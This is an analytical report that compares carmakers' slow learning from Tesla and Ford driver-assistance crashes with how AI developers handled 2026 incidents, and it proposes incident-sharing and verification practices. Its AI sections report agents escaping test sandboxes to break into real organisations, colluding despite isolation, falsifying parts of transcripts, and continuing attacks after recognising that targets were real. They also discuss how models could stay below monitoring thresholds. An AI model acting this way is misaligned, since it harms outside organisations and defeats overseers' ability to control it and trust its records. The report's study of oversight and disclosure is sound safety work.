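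Ford had a better source of information than crashes. Telematic data from the San Antonio car included the times of the driver's eyes-off-road alerts, so Ford could presumably have looked for drivers who repeatedly set off these alerts on ordinary trips. Such data is far more plentiful than crash data, because many of those drivers would have arrived safely. It is not public whether Ford ever did this.

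Unlike Ford, Tesla knew of thousands of crashes through its own telematics, enough to look for patterns in where they happened and what the cars hit. It did not need a rival's experience to learn that Autopilot drivers stop paying attention. Yet it made its largest changes only after NHTSA's investigation led to the 2023 recall. More crash information would have helped Ford, but Tesla's example suggests that a company can have plenty of it and still be slow to act.

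Other carmakers could read Tesla's reports in NHTSA's public database and see that crashes with Autopilot on kept happening. But the database gives only limited information about each incident, and no federal rule required the cars to record what their drivers were doing. The NTSB's investigations supply the missing details for four Tesla crashes and two Ford crashes. These investigations are much more useful for understanding how a safeguard fails than for estimating how often it fails.

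One well-documented crash could have been enough to design an attention timer. Any company that had read the NTSB's account of Williston could have lent its own prototype to a few dozen people for a month, as IIHS and the AgeLab did with the Volvos, and checked whether they learned to silence its warnings as easily as the Williston driver had.

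## How companies learn from other companies' accidents

Researchers have studied how companies in railroads, airlines, banking and several other industries learn from accidents and failures. In the finding closest to the carmakers' situation, American freight railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, through outside investigators' recommendations and regulators' interventions. After the Tesla crashes, the NTSB gave carmakers recommendations of this kind, but US regulators did not turn them into rules.

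### What the studies measured

These studies usually count it as learning when a company has fewer accidents after it or its rivals gain experience. The researchers first account for other factors, such as the company's size and age. This method avoids relying on companies' own accounts, but accidents can also decline for reasons the researchers did not measure.

*My Accident or Yours* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) uses data on US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 to compare four ways of learning. A railroad can analyze its own accident, imitate another railroad's response to one, adopt what outside investigators recommend after a particular accident, or respond to regulation based on accident patterns across the industry. Railroads learned from each other's accidents through the investigators and regulators. Dahlin and Baum conclude that learning from failures is too important to leave to companies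 alone.

An earlier study, *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007), examined the accident costs of the largest freight railroads over the same years. Railroads learned mainly from their own experience when their accident rates were close to the level they aimed for, but learned less from themselves and more from others when their rates were far from it. The two studies overlap too much to count as independent evidence.

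In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) asked whether airlines improve more after accidents with varied causes or with similar ones. They used records of 310 US carriers that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured variety as H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores about 0.64, while one with a mechanical, a pilot and a maintenance error scores about 1.10.

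Airlines whose recent accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, when the average was about 4. Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes make an airline look beyond the pilot. One executive told them about two accidents at his airline within a year. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, a maintenance crew had forgotten to put covers back on the engines. The airline worked out that the pilot and the crew had both been hurrying because it put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

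Haunschild and Sullivan's study is weaker evidence about learning from rivals. Large airlines with varied fleets had fewer accidents as the industry accumulated miles, while smaller, more specialized airlines did not. But Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that aircraft also improve and regulation tightens as miles accumulate. Their result does not show that any airline changed its practices because of a particular competitor's crash.

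The one study of carmakers is also about how companies learn from their own problems. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, analyzed every recall by companies selling passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Voluntary recalls reduced later mandated recalls more than mandated ones did, partly because companies learned more superficially when a recall was forced on them. The railroad finding that regulation helps can still hold, because a mandated recall makes one company repair one fault, while a rule can give every company a reason to act on another company's accident.

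### A flaw in the standard method

Some of this evidence may come from a statistical error. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports a test with simulated data in which nobody learns anything. Each data set contained 1,000 events, and each event had a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of what came before. The researchers ran a common analysis that predicts each result from the running totals of past successes and failures. They found a statistically significant effect closer to half the time, when chance alone should have produced one about 5 percent of the time.

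One reason is that the count of successes rises between two failures while the count of failures stays the same, and each such stretch ends in a failure. More past successes therefore seem to make failure more likely, and the analysis offsets this with an estimate that past failures make it less likely. The other reason is that a running total drifts over time instead of varying around a stable average, which makes the usual significance tests unreliable.

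The paper lists the 2002 airline study, the 2007 railroad study and a study of orbital launches among those that used similar methods, but it does not reanalyze them. It does apply a better method to liver transplants, looking at the next few operations after each failure. It found no direct evidence of learning, and in some versions of the analysis a failure made another failure more likely.

The criticism probably weakens the airline result on varied causes less, because Haunschild and Sullivan counted accidents over a three-year window and gave older ones less weight. Their measure of industry experience is a running total, so the criticism may matter more there. Findings about learning from rivals should avoid the first error, since a company's own result does not automatically change its rivals' accident count, but they could still contain the second.

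### When a rival's failure teaches

Companies don't always fix a hazard they know about, even when another company using the same machine has recommended changes. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Investigators of Air France's 2000 Concorde crash found that the airline had not made them.

Organizations seem to learn more from severe failures. In *Failing to Learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit, using data from 1957 to 2004. These organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and retained the knowledge longer. The size of a failure also influenced how well they learned. The University of Colorado Denver (2010), where Desai worked, summarized the finding by saying that organizations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. Launch failures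 are hard to hide, which may make this industry unusually favorable for learning.

Similarity also affects how much companies learn. *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) examined whether US banks were more likely to survive after other institutions got into trouble. Banks learned more from trouble in their own geographic market than from trouble elsewhere, whether it involved another bank or a thrift, a type of savings institution. They also learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures, but there was no such difference for thrifts.

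This result is surprising because organizations often overlook near-misses. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that near-misses are harder to learn from than obvious failures, since chance helped prevent the bad outcome. The two findings are compatible if other banks could see that a competitor had almost collapsed and how it recovered. When a driver looks at a screen for four seconds and gets home safely, there is no visible warning to learn from.

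Companies also need to see a clear result before they learn from other companies' experience. According to Stanford University, Haunschild and Miner studied 539 corporate acquisitions made between 1988 and 1993 and found that companies used others' experience to choose investment banks only when the results were extremely clear. Companies sometimes still hired well-known banks whose earlier clients had paid high prices.

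The available examples can also mislead companies. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, pointed out that companies mostly observe competitors that survived, because those that failed have disappeared. Carmakers had fatal crashes to study, but they could not easily see how many Autopilot drivers had looked away without crashing, or which driver-monitoring designs a competitor had tested and abandoned.

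A company that blames an accident on an operator may replace that person, assume it has solved the problem, and stop looking for other causes. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organizations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but estimated that their organizations treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy. This gives employees a reason not to report failures. Companies may plausibly also stop looking for causes when they can blame a competitor, but these findings concern how organizations treat their own failures.

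### Confidential reporting in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes that did not end in a crash. It began after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that different parts of the air-travel system were not sharing information, according to AOPA, the pilots' association. Pilots and airlines send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

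NASA analyzes each report, removes details that could identify the reporter and publishes its findings for the aviation community. Under FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA normally removed those details within 72 hours unless it had asked for more information. Confidentiality does not cover reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA forwards to the responsible agency with the reporter's name still on them.

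Reporters get two kinds of protection. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using a report, or anything it learns from one, as evidence for a penalty, except in the case of accidents and crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, but it waives a fine or license suspension if the reporter meets four conditions, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* sets out for drone operators:

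- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver gives a pilot a personal reason to report a mistake, and NASA can then warn other pilots and airlines about it. Drivers have no comparable reason to report that they stopped watching the road.

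There is much less evidence on how many accidents the scheme has prevented. NASA calls it highly successful and told Kelley (2025) that it had inspired similar programs in more than a dozen countries, which is evidence of a good reputation. A safety benefit would be hard to calculate from the reports alone, because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to send them.

A good design also doesn't guarantee that companies will use it. NASA runs a similar program for railroads. Federal agencies believe it could improve safety, but Kelley found that railroads had largely avoided it. Railroads have also resisted recommended repairs. An investigation by Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) described a recurring cycle in which the industry opposed safety measures, the rail regulator failed to act, Congress gave in and more accidents followed. In Muldraugh, Kentucky, in 1980, a derailment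 caused partly by worn rail forced about 6,500 people to evacuate. The three major freight railroads in the investigation did not dispute its findings, though they said they were committed to safety. Dahlin and Baum found that railroads learn from each other on average, but railroads can still resist particular lessons for decades.

### Pooled flight data

In 2007, the FAA and the aviation industry added a program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), to combine data from different airlines. FAA's *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2021) says the program started with only a few carriers, manufacturers, and government and labor representatives. They first worked out who would govern the data and how to remove identifying information.

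Participating airlines contribute recorded flight data and employee safety reports. The MITRE Corporation, which runs a research center for the FAA, holds the data and keeps it confidential. According to *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), a government audit, MITRE can use the data only for information sharing, under the direction of an executive board. Analysts combine the airlines' data with government records, look for hazards and check whether earlier fixes worked.

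Sharing anonymized safety data lets an airline see whether a problem is common without learning which competitor had it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines had no robust way to compare their own safety indicators with the industry's before 2008. By 2019, participants included 47 airlines, 88 business-aircraft operators and five manufacturers, the National Business Aviation Association reported (NBAA, 2019).

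Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* credits ASIAS data with 19 safety enhancements. This is good evidence that participants acted on shared information, but it does not show how many accidents the enhancements prevented. McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* says ASIAS transformed aviation safety, but MITRE published that account of its own work.

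US airlines were also becoming much safer long before the program existed. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86, according to Haunschild and Sullivan's study. Any estimate of the effect of data sharing would have to separate it from this longer improvement.

### The carmakers' partnership

The car industry has a similar arrangement, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which brings together NHTSA and competing automakers, including GM, Nissan and Toyota. MITRE is also the independent operator of this program. Automakers tell it which driver-assistance features each vehicle has, and MITRE matches that information with police crash reports. The companies can then study their combined fleets without giving each other their raw data.

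PARTS produced the industry study of how common lane centering is in new cars, and Tesla did not take part. PARTS has also found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes. No single company could have shown this as convincingly with data from only its own cars.

Equipment lists and police reports show whether a car had lane centering, but usually not whether the driver was using it. They show even less about where the driver was looking. To learn from a case like the San Antonio crash, companies would need to pool data more like airlines' flight recordings, such as how often drivers set off eyes-off-road alerts and how soon they look away again. Tesla's absence matters particularly for this kind of data, because its telematics gave it more reports of Level 2 crashes than all the other carmakers combined.

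### How well this explains the carmakers' record

The explanations differ a lot in how much support they have from the carmakers themselves.

| Possible explanation | Evidence from carmakers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules change designs | Tesla followed the UN timing for hands-off warnings in Europe but waited longer in the United States | Direct |
| NTSB recommendations spread the lesson | Five carmakers answered the 2017 letters, but no known design decision cites them | Direct for awareness, plausible for design |
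| Companies lacked information about how their systems failed | Ford learned of its two fatal BlueCruise crashes weeks late | Direct for Ford |
| Companies dismissed the crashes as Tesla's problem | GM sources contrasted Super Cruise with Autopilot | Direct for the contrast, plausible for the effect |
| Fear of lawsuits discouraged sharing | None found | Plausible |
| Competition discouraged sharing | None found | Plausible |

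The railroad research fits the record fairly well, because American carmakers had recommendations without rules and adopted the safeguards unevenly. The record is harder to square with the research on similarity. Companies that also sold hands-required systems with torque sensors should have had the most to learn from the Williston crash. Yet the carmakers that combined cameras with maps did so for hands-free systems, which were less like Autopilot but had a practical need for both.

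Research on recalls may help explain Tesla's own response. Haunschild and Rhee found that companies' learning was shallow after mandated recalls, and NHTSA's doubts about Tesla's 2023 software update fit that finding. But Tesla had also made only limited changes in the years before NHTSA pressed it, so there is little reason to think it would have learned more without the pressure.

A carmaker might not want to tell competitors about its near-misses because it fears lawsuits. According to a comment quoted in doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, aviation's reluctance to share such information comes from "fear of litigation; fear of regulation; fear of punitive action." NASA's scheme mainly addresses the fear of punitive action. Even if NHTSA promised not to punish a carmaker, a victim's family could still sue it.

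Liability is a much weaker explanation for why a carmaker would ignore another company's accident. The NTSB had already published the cause of the Williston crash, so BMW did not have to disclose anything to learn from it. Legal risk might have encouraged a change, since a weakness could be harder to defend if federal investigators had described it years earlier. No carmaker's internal records show whether legal risk did more to encourage such changes or to discourage them.

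Competition can either hinder or help carmakers learn from each other. Airlines compete too, but they often fly the same aircraft and use the same airports, so one airline's warning can be immediately useful to another. Driver-monitoring software is part of the product a carmaker sells, which gives the company a reason to keep its test results private. But competition can also lead companies to copy a rival's visible safeguards, as they may have done with GM's camera.

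There is better evidence that carmakers saw Tesla as different. GM sources responded to the Williston crash by pointing out that Super Cruise was limited to certain roads and that Tesla's software was unfinished. Both points were reasonable, but they also made it possible to attribute the crash to Tesla's choices without asking whether drivers of GM's cars might look away.

The NTSB tried to show that the problem was not peculiar to Tesla by naming five other cars with the same kind of sensor. NHTSA made the case less clear by closing its first Autopilot investigation without finding a defect. If companies learn from others mainly when results are extremely clear, as Haunschild and Miner found, other carmakers may have learned less because the agencies disagreed. No carmaker is known to have cited NHTSA's decision as a reason for leaving its system unchanged. Ford could not call the weakness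 behind its 2024 crashes peculiar to Tesla, because it told investigators that its cruise control handled stationary vehicles in a way consistent with the rest of the industry.

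## What the record implies for AI developers

In 2026 AI developers faced a problem similar to the carmakers', but with weeks between events instead of years. From July to September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that its AI agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission during tests. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI had disclosed one first, and Anthropic said so publicly. No carmaker is known to have credited a design change to the Williston crash. Meta and Google learned of their cases from a testing contractor they both used, and Google told the public only after a newspaper asked.

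### The order of disclosure

All four companies were measuring how well their models could break into computers, which developers do before release so they can design safeguards against misuse. They meant to confine the models to simulated networks, but the confinement failed each time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents |
| May | Google's model enters three companies' systems |
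| July 11 | OpenAI's agents begin attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies its contractor, Irregular, and contacts the affected organizations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
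| End of July | Irregular alerts Google |
| August 5 | Meta confirms an incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents |

OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that configuration errors had given Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access. Irregular, a security firm, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. It called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and later said that Google's matched the earlier ones.

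Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* also links Irregular to an incident at OpenAI. That incident was presumably separate from the Hugging Face attack, since the attack grew out of experiments that OpenAI ran itself.

Google waited the longest to go public. Irregular told Google about the May incidents at the end of July, but Google disclosed nothing until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026). Google argued that the incidents did not need to be disclosed because they caused no harm and the model stopped each time it detected that the systems were real. By then, Google was one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse, as *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes.

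### What one disclosure changed

The four questions used for the carmakers are easier to answer for Anthropic than for any of them. It knew of the OpenAI incident, changed something, and gave the reason. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had begun a large review of its own tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day. By the next day it had found three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

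The breadth of the search mattered because OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier, while Anthropic's model, Claude, had used a connection that was already open. If Anthropic had checked only whether Claude could repeat OpenAI's breakout, it might have missed its own cases. Similarly, a carmaker that saw the Williston crash as a radar failure would have overlooked its own driver monitoring.

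Anthropic still distinguished itself from OpenAI by describing its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. GM sources had distanced Super Cruise from Autopilot in a similar way, but Anthropic drew its distinction after searching its own records. Its description fits some runs better than others. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, which explains why it mistook real systems for simulated ones. But in four runs, an older version kept going after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

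Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its investigation tools and check its contractors more rigorously. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google defended its model's behavior, and it is unclear what, if anything, the company changed in its tests.

The problem reached both Anthropic and Google through Irregular, their shared supplier, which also passed on the warning. Anthropic's first incident happened in April. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed it then, Irregular could have checked its other customers' tests before Google's went wrong in May. Google heard about the problem within days of Anthropic notifying Irregular. Suppliers may have spread camera monitoring among carmakers in much the same way, but in this case the companies have given dates for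 the warning.

A shared contractor also gives each customer someone to blame. Meta attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" while its own investigation was still under way. Anthropic called the cause a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it were responsible. Anthropic's approach is more useful, because a developer that only asks its contractor to repair the connection will not find out why its own staff missed the problem for three months.

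Whether the changes worked is unknown. Irregular said in August that it had no open issues and was writing a paper on how to contain such tests, but the contractor was assessing its own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentioned in November that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a separate investigation of the hacking incidents.

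### Who reports what, and to whom

AI developers have more ways to share information about incidents than carmakers had in 2017, but most of these channels either keep the information from rivals or let the company decide how much to release.

| Channel | Who reports | What | To whom | Do rivals see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Other members | Members only |
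| 2025 cross-evaluation | OpenAI and Anthropic | Results of testing each other's models | Each other, then the public | Yes |
| METR's August 2026 investigation | METR | How OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, then the public | Yes, after redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside a company | Depends on the terms of access | Depends on the terms of access | Unclear |
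| OpenAI's disclosure framework | OpenAI | Misbehavior it decides to disclose | The public | Yes |
| California law, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Only in anonymized annual summaries, from 2027 |
| New York law, from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not directly |
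| EU rules | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No |

**Sharing between companies.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share safety and security information. Members keep what they share private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement helped in 2026. Anthropic's published timeline includes notifications to Irregular and the affected organizations but no warning to other developers before July 30.

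In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse. The exercise showed that rivals can examine each other's products, but it covered models already on sale, while the 2026 incidents happened inside test systems that a competitor would not normally see.

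**Outside investigators.** METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest thing AI has to an NTSB crash report. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

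OpenAI excluded its own investigation process and planned repairs from this inquiry, and it could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. METR wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the text. It also acknowledged being aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this because it can investigate without a carmaker's invitation.

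METR also collects incidents from many companies, including cases that companies reported to it privately, according to its June progress report (METR, 2026). METR is a little like MITRE, which pools data from competing airlines and carmakers, but METR also investigates the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

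Embedded evaluators would work inside a company instead of visiting by invitation after an incident. Anthropic committed to them in September, as part of a proposal by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Their contribution will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish. Anthropic's earlier arrangements were restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of its own risks using only that account, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

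OpenAI created its own channel for disclosing misalignment after outsiders exposed an incident it had kept quiet. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the activity but decided not to disclose it because it did not consider it a security incident and thought it resembled behavior it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

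On September 16 OpenAI published six more cases along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment staff decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which presumably would have included the Hugging Face attack, have no deadline.

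OpenAI wants the reports to help its competitors. It wrote that they may reveal problems other developers will meet "as their systems reach similar capabilities" (quoted in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*). It is also prepared to publish before it has fixed the behavior, which warns competitors earlier than a finished case study would.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls counts without any injury, but only if this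 materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Most of the 2026 incidents would therefore probably not have qualified. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

An EU code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki case fits none of these categories cleanly. A break-in during a test might count as a cybersecurity breach, but the reports are not public, so competitors would learn of it only if the authorities told them.

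Governments learn about incidents through these laws, but other developers learn little. NHTSA's crash database had gaps, but it was open to every carmaker.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The Tesla and Ford crashes killed people, while the AI incidents exposed passwords and data but injured nobody. The AI record also covers only a few months, which is too short to show whether developers keep applying a lesson. Four other differences affect what developers could copy from the car industry.

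AI developers can change their systems much faster than carmakers can. A carmaker can take years to design and install a new camera, but Anthropic stopped its tests within a day. Their lessons may also become outdated sooner. Three versions of Claude behaved differently after signs emerged that their targets were real, and only the newest stopped, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

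Some details of AI incidents are dangerous to publish. A precise account of how an agent got out of a test environment could help someone attack other systems, whereas a driver who learns that a 0.2-second glance resets Ford's timer can fool only the car they are driving.

Causes are harder to establish. Early coverage of the Hugging Face attack described agents trying to steal the answers to a test. A month later, METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test's automatic scorer worked, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. METR needed AI tools to get through the material and described them as often unreliable, so its account may also change.

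Antitrust law matters in both industries, but AI developers, unlike the carmakers, are discussing coordinated delays. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. A warning that a contractor's test machines are connected to the internet seems similar. An agreement among rivals to delay their next models until everyone has fixed the problem would be much riskier, because it restricts what they sell.

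### Detect incidents before trying to share them

Ford could not warn anyone about crashes it did not know about, and several AI developers were in the same position. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed in its records for up to three months. Google learned of its own from Irregular. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one OpenAI case, in which a model uploaded a file in order to cite it, to October 2025. According to Financial Express, what appears to be the same case was discovered on May 25, 2026, seven months later.

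Developers should therefore monitor agents during tests and search their old records whenever a competitor discloses a new kind of incident. They should publish the result, even if they find nothing, along with the number of runs searched. Anthropic is a good model because it reported six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, a rate other developers could compare with their own. Without the number of runs, the company that searches hardest would look the most dangerous, as Tesla does in NHTSA's crash counts.

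The search should include cases in which a model reached a real system and then stopped. Google treated such cases as evidence that its model had behaved well. That may be true, but the cases also showed that the test environment was open to real systems, which matters because the next model might not stop.

None of the four differences is much of an obstacle. The search happens inside one company, so it doesn't expose dangerous details or involve an agreement with rivals. Staff can recognize an unauthorized connection before they understand why it happened. Fast updates make the work more urgent, since each new model may escape in a way the last one did not.

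Crash investigators may find that a car's event recorder lost data, but they do not have to consider whether Autopilot altered the record. METR, however, found that AI agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. AI developers therefore need a second record, such as a log of network traffic, that the agent cannot alter.

### Include newcomers and contractors

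The NTSB did not send its 2017 letters to Ford, which launched BlueCruise about four years later. A membership club for AI developers would also leave out later entrants, and it would have less time to add them, because a new AI company could build a capable agent in much less than four years.

The Forum's agreement binds its members, and the Forum's founders were among the largest American developers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has also reported an incident of this kind, according to The Indian Express. So warnings should reach any developer that tests agents able to attack other computers, including small and foreign companies, as well as the contractors that run the tests. Irregular could alert several developers at once because it worked for all of them.

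The US government may be leaving a similar gap. In August, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be exempt from the administration's planned voluntary safety testing. The exemption covers tests, not incident reports, but developers outside the program would have one less chance to learn what others had found.

Sharing a warning with more organizations makes it harder to keep dangerous details secret, so the warning should come in two parts. Everyone would get a short notice of what to check, such as whether a supposedly sealed test environment can reach the internet. The technical details would go only to organizations that need them and can protect them. Anthropic's public post already provided the short notice. An open notice should also raise fewer antitrust concerns than a private one, because it gives no group of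 competitors an advantage over the rest. It can also go out before the cause is known, because a company can check its test environments for internet connections without knowing why another company's agents looked for one.

The notices also need a permanent archive. A company that starts testing agents in 2028 should be able to find the warnings from 2026, just as Ford's engineers could have found the Williston report on the NTSB's website.

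### Publish causes and thresholds as well as the safeguard

Ford's system had the gaze camera the NTSB wanted, but a software rule let drivers defeat it with brief glances. An AI company's safeguards could have similar weaknesses that terms like "isolated test environment" and "transcript monitoring" don't reveal. Other developers would learn more if the company reported which connections it checked, how often it checked them, what triggers an alarm, how long the alarm takes, and whether it stops the agent or only sends somebody a message.

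Companies should also state the threshold at which they disclose an incident. In September, Google's threshold was harm, and OpenAI's, in the wiki case, was a security breach. Under either threshold, near-misses go undisclosed, and organizations already find those hard to learn from. OpenAI has said that it will develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Such joint criteria might never be finished, just as NHTSA and SAE never wrote a driver-monitoring standard, so a rough threshold that one company publishes now may be more useful.

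This proposal conflicts most with the need for secrecy. An attacker who knew the exact alarm threshold could stay below it, and so could a model that had seen the threshold in its training data. Companies can publish the type of cause and the speed of the response, and give the exact settings to an outside evaluator. They also need to separate safety reasons for withholding information from commercial ones. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from its agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100.

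METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an extreme example, though it concerns the speed of Anthropic's research rather than an incident. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." That is a fair reason to withhold training methods, but it would be a poor one for withholding the cause of a security failure that competitors might share. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,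 which shows readers where the gaps are, and incident reports could include a similar table.

When the cause of an incident is uncertain, an AI developer should publish two reports. The first should come within days and state what happened and what remains unknown. The second should follow once investigators understand the cause, and should correct any errors in the first. The NTSB took 16 months to explain the Williston crash, and an AI developer might replace the model involved more than once in that time. But a company that publishes only the early report risks spreading a wrong diagnosis. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The second report would need to draw on that material, even if the company cannot publish it.

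Antitrust law is a smaller problem as long as each company sets its own thresholds and the reports leave out prices, release dates and plans for future models.

### Verify that companies have adopted the change

The NTSB graded the carmakers' letters, NHTSA declined to develop a test, and IIHS later rated most of the systems it tested poor. AI developers have so far offered only their own assurances, as the carmakers did in their letters. Anthropic has promised better monitoring and Irregular says it has fixed the problem, but neither has published an outside test. METR's investigation of OpenAI did not cover the planned repairs.

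A fairly simple check could be for an evaluator to enter a test environment that the developer describes as sealed and try to contact a harmless server that the evaluator controls. The evaluator would record whether the connection went through, whether anyone noticed and how long that took. The equivalent test for a car is to drive it onto an excluded road and try to switch the automation on. The evaluator does not need to know why an agent might try to get out, so the uncertainty about causes matters less.

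A passing result could be out of date within weeks, because the developer may change the environment or introduce a more capable model. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the check after every major change and at random times. Embedded evaluators could do this more easily than a team that visits for six days. A failed check would reveal a weakness that others could exploit, which justifies giving the company a short, fixed period to repair it before the result becomes public. If an independent body runs the tests, the companies need not exchange anything with each other, which should avoid most antitrust problems.

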